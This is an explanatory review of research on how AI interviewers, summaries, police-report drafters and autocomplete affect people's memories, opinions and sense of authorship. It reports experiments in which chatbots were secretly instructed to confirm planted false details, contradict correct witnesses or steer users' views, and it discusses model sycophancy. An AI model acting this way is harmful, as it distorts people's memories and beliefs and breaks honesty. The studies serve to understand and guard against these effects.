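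Zahraei and colleagues had seven models summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, but almost none reversed the claim. The models mostly weakened it, for example by writing that the person "claims" something the post had stated as fact. So if a user says that a vaccine made them ill, an assistant could write that they suspect it did.

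## Do AI interviewers and AI summaries produce false memories?

Research on AI rewriting shows that people often approve text that misstates their views, but most of it doesn't establish what they remember afterwards. Three experiments have tested memory directly. In the first, an AI interviewer questioned people who had watched a video of a robbery. In the second, people read an AI summary of an article or discussed the article with a chatbot. In the third, people read an AI-generated police report. All three experiments deliberately gave some participants false information, so they can show how an AI's errors affect memory, but not how often ordinary assistants make such errors.

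### An interviewer that confirms false details

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Elizabeth Loftus, 2024) reports what seems to be the first experiment on false memories from talking to a language model. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery at a shop, had them play a short game of Pac-Man, and then split them into four groups of 50.

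The control group got no questions at this stage. The survey group answered 25 yes-or-no questions on a form, five of which contained a false assumption. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that went straight to the next question after each answer. The fourth group got them from a chatbot running on GPT-4, which also commented on the answers. Both chatbot groups believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

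After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five asked about the false details, such as whether the participant had seen the robbers arrive by car, and any answer on the "yes" side counted as a false memory. Participants answered the same questions again a week later.

| Group | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
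|---|---|---|
| No questions (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are the average share of the five false details that each group accepted. The GPT-4 group accepted 1.82 of the five on average, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues sometimes describe this as the share of users who were misled, but the average and spread of the scores imply that at least two-thirds of the group accepted one or more false details.

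On the day of the video, the GPT-4 group accepted significantly more false details than any other group. The scripted chatbot and survey groups did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that a chat window or police label made the questions more misleading. The two chatbots differed mainly in their feedback.

### What did the chatbot tell people?

The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to back up the false details. If a participant's answer agreed with one, the chatbot was told to use phrases such as "in line with the evidence" and usually to add supporting details. When one participant answered "yes" to the question about the security camera, the chatbot replied "Your answer is correct" and added that the camera had "likely captured crucial footage of the robbers' vehicle".

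The chatbot also pushed back against people who were right. One participant correctly doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this didn't match its records, that a tattoo would have been easy to miss and that few people had noticed it. The participant later reported having seen one.

The experiment therefore tested feedback that confirmed planted falsehoods. An ordinary paraphrase doesn't usually come with a claim to have checked the police records, and a participant who believed that claim had a good reason to defer to it. But the reply about the camera also restated the participant's answer, expanding what was only a "yes" into a full sentence in which the robbers dropped off a car. A participant who was thinking about the camera might not have meant to say anything about a car.

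The chatbot repeated the false detail, elaborated on it, cited evidence and sometimes appealed to what other people had seen. The experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also can't show that AI feedback is worse than human feedback, since nobody received the same comments from a person. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Maria Zaragoza and others in which confirming feedback from human interviewers also increased false memories. Loftus told The Atlantic that giving people feedback about their answers will affect them.

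AI may add a habit of giving this kind of feedback without being told to. Chan and colleagues point to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users at the expense of the truth. A sycophantic assistant might confirm and embellish a user's mistake, though it wouldn't invent the tattoo to begin with.

### How much of the effect was left after a week?

The GPT-4 group's false memories did not fade over the following week, as Chan and colleagues emphasise, but the control group's nearly doubled. On the first day, the GPT-4 group had accepted over three times as many false details as the control group, a gap of about 26 percentage points. A week later, the ratio was 1.8 and the gap was 16 points.

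The control group may have picked up the details from the memory test. Its members first came across the car and the tattoo when the researchers asked whether they had seen them. A week later, some may have remembered the details but not where they came from. Chan and colleagues also suggest that such source-monitoring errors explain the rise.

After a week, only the difference between the GPT-4 and control groups was still statistically significant. The GPT-4 group's false-memory rate was about eight points higher than those of the survey and scripted-chatbot groups, but with around 50 people in each group, this could be chance. The study is good evidence that misleading questions followed by confirming feedback can leave false memories that last a week, but it is much less certain that the feedback had a lasting effect of its own.

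The finding about confidence is also weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 3, average confidence in false memories on the first day was 1.02 in the GPT-4 group and 0.475 in the control group. Anyone who reported a false memory scored at least 1 for it, so the control group's average must include zeros from cases where there was no false memory. Part of the gap must therefore reflect how many false memories people had, rather than how sure they were of them.

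### What if nobody tells the chatbot to mislead?

Being interviewed by a chatbot can help memory. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, tested 90 people who witnessed a mock event. Ten minutes later, a third gave a brief account to ChatCharlie, a third gave one to a human interviewer, and the rest gave none. A week later, everyone had a full interview in person.

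The ChatCharlie group recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 52 for people who had first spoken to a human and 38 for those who had given no early account. About 89% of what the ChatCharlie group said was accurate, against 85% for the group with no early account. The ChatCharlie group made 6.6 errors on average and the human-interview group 4.4, but the number of errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

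ChatCharlie asks witnesses a set series of questions, based on British police guidance for first accounts, and stores their answers. It was not built to tell witnesses whether they are right. The contrast with the GPT-4 interviewer suggests that the content of the conversation matters more than whether a machine conducts it.

Most people who want help with a statement will use a general-purpose assistant, which falls somewhere between these two designs. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 28 people watch a 36-second surveillance video of a robbery and, fifteen minutes later, write a witness statement with GPT's help. Some used the default version, while others used one the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for interviewing eyewitnesses. An hour after finishing, participants answered questions about the video.

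Some people with the default version had it build on what they already remembered, some treated it as a memory coach, and some asked it for details they might have missed. Asking for missed details is risky because a model that has only the user's description can do little more than guess what else happened. In the default group, people who felt they clearly understood the event were more likely to trust GPT's output. In the guided group, people's sense of how clearly they remembered the event was a better guide to how well they did. The default group also judged the intruder more harshly.

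These results are only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and nobody was tested without GPT for comparison. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, Brandon May and Rebecca Milne (2026) report from their continuing research that AI systems that validate and elaborate on people's accounts can make recall significantly less accurate. Their article gives no figures, but the finding fits Chan and colleagues' result.

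### Is a misleading summary as harmful as a misleading conversation?

In a later experiment, several of the same researchers compared AI summaries with chatbot discussions (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025, *Slip Through the Chat*). They had 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, one group did nothing further with the article, while the others either read a GPT-4o summary of it or discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot. In each case, the AI was honest with half of the people and mixed false points in with true ones for the other half, which made five groups of 36 in total.

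Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, describes the test that followed. Participants saw fifteen points, ten from the article and five false, and answered yes, no or unsure to whether each had appeared in the article. Anyone who answered "yes" to a false point that the AI had supplied would be crediting the article with something that came from the AI. This source error differs from the one that a restatement might cause, in which people credit themselves instead.

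People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less sure of their correct memories than people who had dealt with an honest AI. A misleading conversation can evidently make people doubt correct memories as well as give them false details.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues report in their abstract that the misleading summary increased false memories, but according to Hedrih, the increase over the control group was slight and could have been due to chance. Both statements can be true if the abstract describes a difference in averages that was not statistically significant. Until that is settled, the experiment shouldn't count as evidence that a misleading AI summary causes false memories.

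The study isn't good evidence that summaries are harmless either. By a standard calculation, a comparison between two groups of 36 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is close to the average misinformation effect across fifty years of research. If the true effect of a summary were half that, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three.

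The conversation may have done more harm because the false points came up more often, because people had to think about them to reply, or because it took longer. The experiment tested only memory of a news article, and only straight afterwards. People who had described their own lives would have more to check a false summary against, and perhaps more reason to object to it.

### How does AI write a police report?

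This question arises in everyday police work when an officer reads an AI-drafted report of an incident they have just been through. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, describes the usual process, in which a language model drafts the report from the audio of the officer's body-worn camera. The officer then fills in a few blanks, edits the text and submits it. The report is often the only official record of the incident, and it can affect whether someone is charged, held before trial or offered a plea bargain.

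Draft One, made by the American company Axon, is the best-selling product, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. Other products work from facts the officer types in or from a spoken interview with the officer, and some also analyse the video. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) points out that nobody knew at the time how many American police departments used such tools.

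Some errors are easy to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* mentions a draft from Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because a film had been playing in the background. Others look like something an assistant might add to a complaint about work. In a 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave an AI notes on an assault that recorded, without a reason, that the victim had not been taken to a medical facility. The AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had given it, and it could make the victim's injuries seem less serious.

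When police officers write statements for witnesses, as they do in England and Wales, the witness may sign the statement and later believe the officer's additions. When AI drafts a police report, the officer is in the witness's position. The officer experiences the incident, reads an account of it that may contain errors, and has to testify months later, which matches the three stages of a misinformation experiment. Officers typically rely on their reports to get the details right in court, so they may reread the same error just before testifying.

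An officer who writes a report from scratch has to recall the incident first. If an AI drafts the report from the camera's recording, the officer can read its version before putting anything into their own words. The Federation of American Scientists' memo raises this as a concern because it leaves no account of the officer's experience from before the AI's text could influence it. A microphone also misses much of what an officer relies on, such as what they could see from where they stood or why they felt threatened. If a draft fills one of those gaps wrongly, the recording may not show the error.

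An officer has some advantages over a participant in a misinformation experiment. Most of the draft will probably be accurate, it may remind the officer of things they would have left out, and the officer knows they are responsible for the text. But when the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct reports containing invented details, omissions and events in the wrong order, the officers missed many of the problems, including an incorrect statement that a suspect had been holding a knife. The exercise took place outside normal police work, and the officers had no training in editing AI text, so trained officers might do better on real reports.

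Supervisors may not know which reports need a closer look. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, describes a study in which 92 senior officers read reports from a set of 80 that included 20 drafted with Draft One. The officers had an average of 22 years' experience of approving reports, but they did no better than chance at identifying the ones AI had drafted.

### Can checking the draft protect memory?

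*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether errors in an AI-generated police report affect what people remember. In the study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated how they perceived the incident.

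The misinformation significantly impaired people's memory and changed their view of what had happened. The effect was larger for people who identified strongly with the police. Officers presumably identify with the police more than most people do, so they may be more susceptible to errors in a police report.

Spearing and colleagues also tried two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the report, and having them watch body-camera footage of the incident. The published abstract describes these as "largely effective" at reducing the harm, but the team's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, says they gave only "partial protection".

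The participants only read about the incident, so the result may not apply fully to officers who were there. Officers might be less likely to confuse the draft with their memories of sights and sounds, because a real confrontation is much less like a written report than a written summary is. But the participants had one accurate, orderly account to compare the report with, while an officer has to rely on a memory that may be patchy from the start.

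Any officer with enough time could look for errors, but people can only find errors that conflict with something they remember or can look up. An officer who never knew why the victim stayed could easily miss an error like "The victim refused transport."

Footage lets the officer check a written account, and a small study supports using it this way. In *Law and (rec)order*, eleven officers wrote statements about a training exercise, watched footage from their own eyewear cameras and then amended their statements. The statements became more accurate, though some errors remained, and there were too few officers for a statistical test. However, Discover magazine reports research suggesting that a false police report can make people remember things in body-camera footage that were never there.

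Officers could also write down what they remember before they see the AI's draft. The Federation of American Scientists' memo advises police departments to decide whether to require this. This would create a record the AI had not influenced, which a lawyer or supervisor could compare with the final report. But it might not protect the memory itself. In LaPaglia and Chan's experiments, students who had just recalled an event were more likely to absorb errors from a smooth retelling of it, and an AI draft is a smooth retelling. Writing two accounts would also use up much of the time the software is supposed to save.

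### What do vendors and lawmakers do about it?

Vendors sell these tools mainly on speed. Truleo and Axon have claimed that AI can cut report-writing time by 80% to 90%, but the most rigorous study cited in the Federation of American Scientists' memo found no saving. To detect careless checking, Axon has a product that puts deliberate errors into drafts. If an officer submits a report with those errors still in it, they didn't read it properly. The memo criticizes the planted errors for being unlike those that AI tends to make. An officer could learn to catch them and still miss "refused transport". The method also can't show whether the draft has changed what officers remember, because it only tests whether they read it.

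Utah and California have passed laws on AI-assisted police reports. In Utah, a report must carry a disclaimer that describes the AI's role, and its author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California also requires a disclaimer, and police agencies there must keep the AI's first draft and a record of every later change.

Disclaimers are a cue for courts and defence lawyers to look more closely, but they may do little for the person reading the draft. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 people. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning just as it did when they believed a human had written it, and adding a disclaimer made no difference. A more thorough warning about AI lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly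 reduce that article's influence. These experiments measured reasoning, not memory, but Loftus and colleagues report a similar limit in memory research. Warnings given before the misinformation work in the short term but lose their effect after long delays, which matters here because an officer may not testify for a year.

California's rule on keeping drafts is more useful for tracing where a detail came from. If an officer testifies that a victim refused help, a lawyer can check whether that detail first appeared in the AI's draft and whether the recording supports it. But the draft can't show what the officer remembered before reading it. If the recording doesn't show whether the victim refused, the officer may still sincerely remember a refusal, and there may be no way to tell whether the memory came from the incident or the draft.

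## Do AI-supplied words change opinions, and do people remember whose they were?

Röttger and colleagues showed that people approve AI paragraphs that overstate their views, but did not ask for those views again afterwards. Other researchers have done so, mostly in studies of autocomplete, in which a language model offers to finish the user's sentence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a writer who typed "In my view" in an essay on whether the death penalty should be illegal. The model suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. If the writer accepts the suggestion, that argument appears in the essay as their own.

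Autocomplete suggests words before users have said what they think, so it isn't a restatement. But like a restatement with added content, it puts statements in the user's name that the user didn't supply.

### How far did opinions move?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large experiment of this kind. In it, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest got suggestions from GPT-3, with hidden instructions steering it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

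In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Each shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect on what people wrote was more than twice as large, so they didn't come to believe everything they had put in their posts.

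Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had thought before the task. These recollections leaned slightly towards the assistant's side too, by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions. But the lean suggests that some people misremembered their old view as closer to their new one, unless the groups happened to differ from the start.

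*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026, *Science Advances*) reports two further experiments by several of the same researchers, with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes the details in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without autocomplete.

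In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others.

People who wrote with the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. That is about the average shift you would see if half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" towards yes. In the second experiment, participants moved away from their own earlier answers, while the control group did not. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than autocomplete.

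Some of the suggestions may have contained good arguments, and it's reasonable to be persuaded by those. The worry is that people didn't realise their opinions were changing. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the 2023 study, 30% of participants noticed an imbalance when the assistant argued against their view, but only 10% did when it argued for their view. A restatement that exaggerates what a user already thinks may be just as hard to spot.

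In both studies, the researchers made the assistants one-sided. In the 2023 study, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested argued for its assigned side. An ordinary assistant is presumably less consistently one-sided, so these results show that biased suggestions can change opinions, but not whether a typical chat does. The researchers also didn't check whether the new opinions lasted.

### Why didn't the warnings work?

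In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, as saying that "nothing helped".

Warnings work better in memory research, where they cut the misinformation effect by more than half in Blank and Launay's analysis. This is possibly because someone who learns that an account contained false details can ignore it and try to recall what they saw. But an argument about fracking can still seem convincing after you learn that the software was biased, and you may have no clear earlier opinion to go back to. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that a warning might need to appear next to the suggestion.

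### Do people come to believe what they have written?

People can come to believe what they put into words, which psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect. Higgins and Rholes first demonstrated it in 1978. Their participants read an ambiguous description of a man called Donald, then described him without naming him to a listener who had to identify him. Before describing him, they learned whether the listener liked or disliked Donald. They slanted their descriptions to suit the listener, and later remembered Donald with the same slant. People who expected to describe him but never did showed no such bias, so knowing the listener's attitude wasn't enough to cause it.

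Later experiments have typically kept the ambiguous description, according to *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*. Trust in the audience also seems to matter. In *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) studied people addressing a larger audience. Participants slanted their messages when they trusted the audience's judgement and saw it as a real group, and their own impressions then shifted in the same direction.

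If this explains the effect of AI-supplied words, a user who only answers "yes" to "so you feel undervalued by your manager" should be less affected than one who then repeats the idea in their own words. Consistent with this, Strandberg and colleagues found that false answers had more effect on people who gave reasons for them.

The autocomplete results only partly fit this explanation. Writing with the suggestions changed opinions more than reading a list of the same arguments did, and the researchers conclude in their abstract that the assistant worked partly by getting people to put biased views into their own writing. But the suggestions also appeared while people were writing, responded to what they had just typed, and may have held their attention better than a list. An earlier abstract, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes more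 cautiously that the information in the suggestions doesn't fully explain the shift. The experiment supports this conclusion more directly.

Roughly 30% of participants accepted none of the suggested words, yet Dolan reports that their opinions shifted too. This is awkward for a saying-is-believing explanation, which should require them to have said something. However, these participants chose to reject the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group to begin with, which makes this comparison less secure than the main result.

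But they may have used the AI's ideas without using its words. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers often read suggestions before they had worked out what they wanted to say, then developed ideas the AI had introduced. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

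Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. When the AI suggested something about a topic, that topic was more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after they accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The influence could partly run the other way, since the model bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. But a writer could still reject every suggestion about cyberbullying and then write about it in their own words because the AI had raised it.

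Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism, and described three possibilities. People may adjust their opinion because it is uncomfortable to have written something they don't believe. They may read what they wrote and infer their opinion from it, as they might infer someone else's. Or the one-sided arguments may come to mind more easily when people take the survey. Only the last could explain a change of opinion in someone who read the suggestions but wrote nothing in line with them.

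### When does AI wording leave opinions alone?

In the autocomplete studies, the AI supplied both an opinion and the words for it. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to wording alone. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans with someone who disagreed with them about gun laws and had each pair chat online. In some chats, GPT-3 intercepted one person's messages before they were sent and offered three alternatives. One was more polite, another acknowledged that the other person's view was legitimate, and the third restated the other person's point to show that the sender had understood it. The sender could choose any of these, edit them or send the original.

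Senders accepted a rephrasing about two-thirds of the time. Neither their views on gun policy nor their partners' changed more than those of people in chats without the assistant. The researchers had designed the tool to preserve each sender's position, and the rephrased messages covered the same topics as the originals, though comparing topics would not reveal whether a rephrasing had softened the sender's position. The senders had also written their own message first, whereas autocomplete users were still working out what to write.

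People's views on gun policy seem more likely to have stayed the same because the AI added nothing about policy than because they were too fixed to move. People also tend to have strong opinions about the death penalty, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues included that topic in their experiment. The gun experiment could still have missed a small effect, particularly as only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to the planned length.

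The AI did add expressions of respect, and people who used it became more willing to respect and listen to opponents on gun policy in general. Saying-is-believing would predict this change in someone who keeps sending messages like "I can see you care a lot about this issue". But their partners, who had no AI help with their own messages, changed at least as much. A friendlier conversation could explain both changes. When Argyle and colleagues contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

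A chatbot that argues openly is a different case. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above the midpoint and for a stricter judgement if it was below.

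| Direction the chatbot argued | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neither (control scenarios, 47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes were still there after two weeks. Teng and colleagues say the changes had grown, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

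The design may also exaggerate the effect. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, whatever happens in between, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle. The control ratings were already near the middle, so their average couldn't show this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out, but with so few participants the size of the effect remains uncertain.

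They also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, since you can like someone while knowing that they are trying to change your mind. The study shows that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on moral judgements, but not that a paraphrase can, because the chatbot argued in its own voice.

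### What is it like to read an AI's version of yourself?

Some mental health tools rewrite a person's account of a problem in a more constructive way, a technique therapists call cognitive reframing. The rewritten version often stays in the first person, so "I failed" may become "I am learning". In *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026), 28 people, all but one of them graduate students, wrote about a recent stressful experience. They then read a version that GPT-4o had reframed and discussed their reactions in an interview.

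After reading it, three-quarters reported less intense emotion, and 61% reported fewer negative feelings. The study had no comparison group, so some of this might have happened anyway after they wrote about the problem. But the interviews suggest that the restating itself helped. One person said the AI's version saved them the effort of feeling something and finding words for it at the same time. Another found it hard to name feelings that had run together, and the AI separated them.

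In one case, the AI supplied the word "beneficial" to describe a participant's past relationship. The participant said they had never thought of it that way and that the word helped them reflect. The word counts as added content under the definition used here, and the participant welcomed it knowing it came from the AI.

At the same time, 79% felt less ownership of the reframed text than of their own, and 68% felt it was less true to who they currently were. About half felt it was closer to the person they wanted to be. Participants reacted differently to the use of the first person. One said it made the suggestions feel like they were "really coming from me", while another said the AI was "putting words in my mouth".

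That second participant had also felt heard when the AI used the word "often", because a statement without it would have been too absolute. But they objected when the AI had them commit to embracing their identity, which they weren't confident enough to say out loud. They said they were open to suggestions from another voice as long as it didn't pretend to be them. Another participant complained that the AI had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of the story and given it a happy ending.

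These people had good reason to notice the AI's changes. They had just written the original, they knew the tool was meant to alter it, and the researchers asked them to mark what they liked and disliked. Yang and colleagues did not ask them later which thoughts had been their own.

### Whose idea was it a week later?

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) did test whether people remembered where ideas came from, though with less personal material. They gave 184 people eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants produced five ideas of one to three keywords, and later a sentence explaining each idea. They worked alone on half the ideas and half the sentences. For the rest, they used a GPT-4.1 mini chatbot and had to paste in its text, which they could shorten but not otherwise change.

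This gave four combinations, depending on whether the idea and the sentence came from the person or the chatbot. About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had come up with the sentence alone or with AI. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about memory.

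| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

(The percentages are estimates from Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model.)

People were much worse at remembering where an idea came from when the idea and the sentence had different origins. The largest drop was for AI ideas that participants had explained in their own words. Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower for these than for work done entirely alone (an odds ratio of 0.05). This figure compares odds, so it doesn't mean that almost nobody answered correctly.

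Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For work done alone, 92.4% of answers were right and 7.6% were wrong, so the odds were about 12 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.05 gives 0.6 to 1, or 0.6 right answers out of every 1.6, which is about 38%. The share of correct answers therefore fell by 55 percentage points. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so people did worse than chance, claiming the AI's idea as their own more often than not.

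Part of the reason may be that the test showed people the sentence but not the original keywords. Someone who recognised their own sentence could reasonably have assumed that the idea was theirs too. That assumption would be right when the idea and the sentence came from the same source and wrong when they didn't, which is roughly the pattern in the table. If so, people were inferring the idea's source from the wording, as they often do according to source monitoring theory, but they were still wrong about whose idea it was when the sources differed.

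Zindulka and colleagues used a second model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a text remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences.

Participants didn't know how unreliable their answers were. When the AI had supplied an idea and they had explained it themselves, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, but only 38% of their answers were correct. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. At the end of the study, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

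Suppose an assistant tells a user that they feel undervalued by their manager, and the user then explains this to a friend in their own words. The idea came from the AI and the wording from the user, which is the combination people got wrong most often. In a faithful paraphrase, the idea is the user's and the wording is the AI's. People credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas in that combination, so a user might disown a view they held because they remember reading it in an assistant's reply.

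The comparison is loose because participants had asked the chatbot for ideas and chosen which to use, and because a claim about your manager is probably more memorable than one about ocean plastic. Zindulka and colleagues did not test paraphrases or summaries, but they expect that these could make it even harder to tell the user's contributions from the AI's, since they build on existing text. Outside the experiment, users can often check the chat history if they think to.

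None of these experiments measured both opinion change and memory for its source in the same people. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias straight after they finished writing. Those participants knew where the suggestions had come from, yet their opinions had shifted just as far. A user who correctly remembers that the assistant brought up the manager might still find it easier to reconsider the idea.

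## How can an experiment tell clarifying a view from implanting one?

Researchers can check whether a barn that someone remembers was in the film they watched, but they have no similar record of whether a user already felt undervalued by their manager before the assistant suggested it.

Asking users what they used to think doesn't reliably show whether the assistant clarified their view or implanted it. Wood (1982), in *The retrieval of attitude relevant information from memory*, cites evidence that people tend to recall their earlier opinions as similar to their current ones, even when they have only just changed their minds. A user whose grievance came from the assistant and a user who had felt it for months might both sincerely say "I've always thought so".

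The user's original message is a better record, because comparing it with the assistant's version shows what the assistant added. But the message only contains what the user said, and people often feel things they haven't said.

### Is there a view before there are words for it?

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought people often already have a view in rough form before it is clarified. In his 1977 essay *What is human agency?*, he argued that people don't just have desires but also judge how worthy those desires are. For example, someone might hold back a spiteful remark because making it would be petty, even though they would enjoy it. Taylor called this strong evaluation, and Meijer (2018) treats it as Taylor's central concept in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*.

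To judge desires in this way, people need words like "petty", and Taylor called finding those words "articulation". Articulation starts from a vague or confused sense of what matters and changes that sense. Someone who starts calling their tiredness "resentment" may come to feel it differently. But Taylor also held that some articulations are more faithful than others, so people can be wrong about themselves.

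On this view, an assistant may help by adding to what a user said. It offers words, the user checks whether they fit, and "yes" means they do. One participant in Yang and colleagues' study seems to have had this experience. He said the AI's version of his story included things that were correct "even though I hadn't considered them".

Research on decisions, however, suggests that people don't always have a settled preference to report. Suppose one bet offers an 80% chance of winning $10 and another a 10% chance of winning $80, so both are worth $8 on average. Many people choose the first kind of bet but put a higher price on the second. If they had a settled preference, they should favor the same bet both times. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic concludes from such reversals that people often construct their preferences while answering. A later book with the same title, edited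 by Lichtenstein and Slovic, raises the question of whether people must sometimes do this "on the spot, using whatever cues are available".

An AI's restatement is one such cue, and it arrives while the user is working out what they think. If Lichtenstein and Slovic are right about this kind of case, the user may say "yes" to a restatement that doesn't match any view they held before.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Taylor accepted that words shape what they describe, and Slovic says that people construct preferences often, but not always. Someone whose manager has passed them over for promotion three times probably won't accept an assistant's suggestion that the manager values them, however well it is worded. An experiment can't settle what a half-formed view is, but it can measure how much people's existing views limit which wordings they accept.

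### Why test the opposite restatement?

Suppose an assistant could answer "I'm tired of my job" in two ways. One reply says that the user's manager undervalues them. The other says that the manager values them but the work has become tiresome. Both fit the user's message, but they contradict each other about the manager. If the user already had a half-formed view of the manager, at most one reply can match it, and the user should resist the other. If the user would adopt whichever view the reply gave them, the restatement implanted that view.

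A person can't have the same conversation for the first time twice, so researchers have to randomly assign each person to one version. This makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose 30% of people adopt "undervalued" when the assistant uses that word, and 25% of another group adopt "valued" when it uses that one. People may be believing whatever the assistant tells them, or perhaps 30% of people had felt undervalued all along, a different 25% had felt valued, and each reply clarified the view of the people it suited.

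Group results prove that some people would adopt either version only when the two percentages add up to more than 100. If 70% would adopt one version and 60% would adopt its opposite, at least 30% would adopt either, because 70 + 60 − 100 = 30. If the total is 100 or less, the overlap could be large or zero.

Research on human interviewers comes close to this test. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) reanalysed 40 interviews in which the interviewer asked 8 to 12 questions that assumed either that the person was outgoing or that they were shy. A typical question was "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" The assumption matched the person's personality only about half the time, but people went along with it 97% of the time, and whether it was true of them made little difference.

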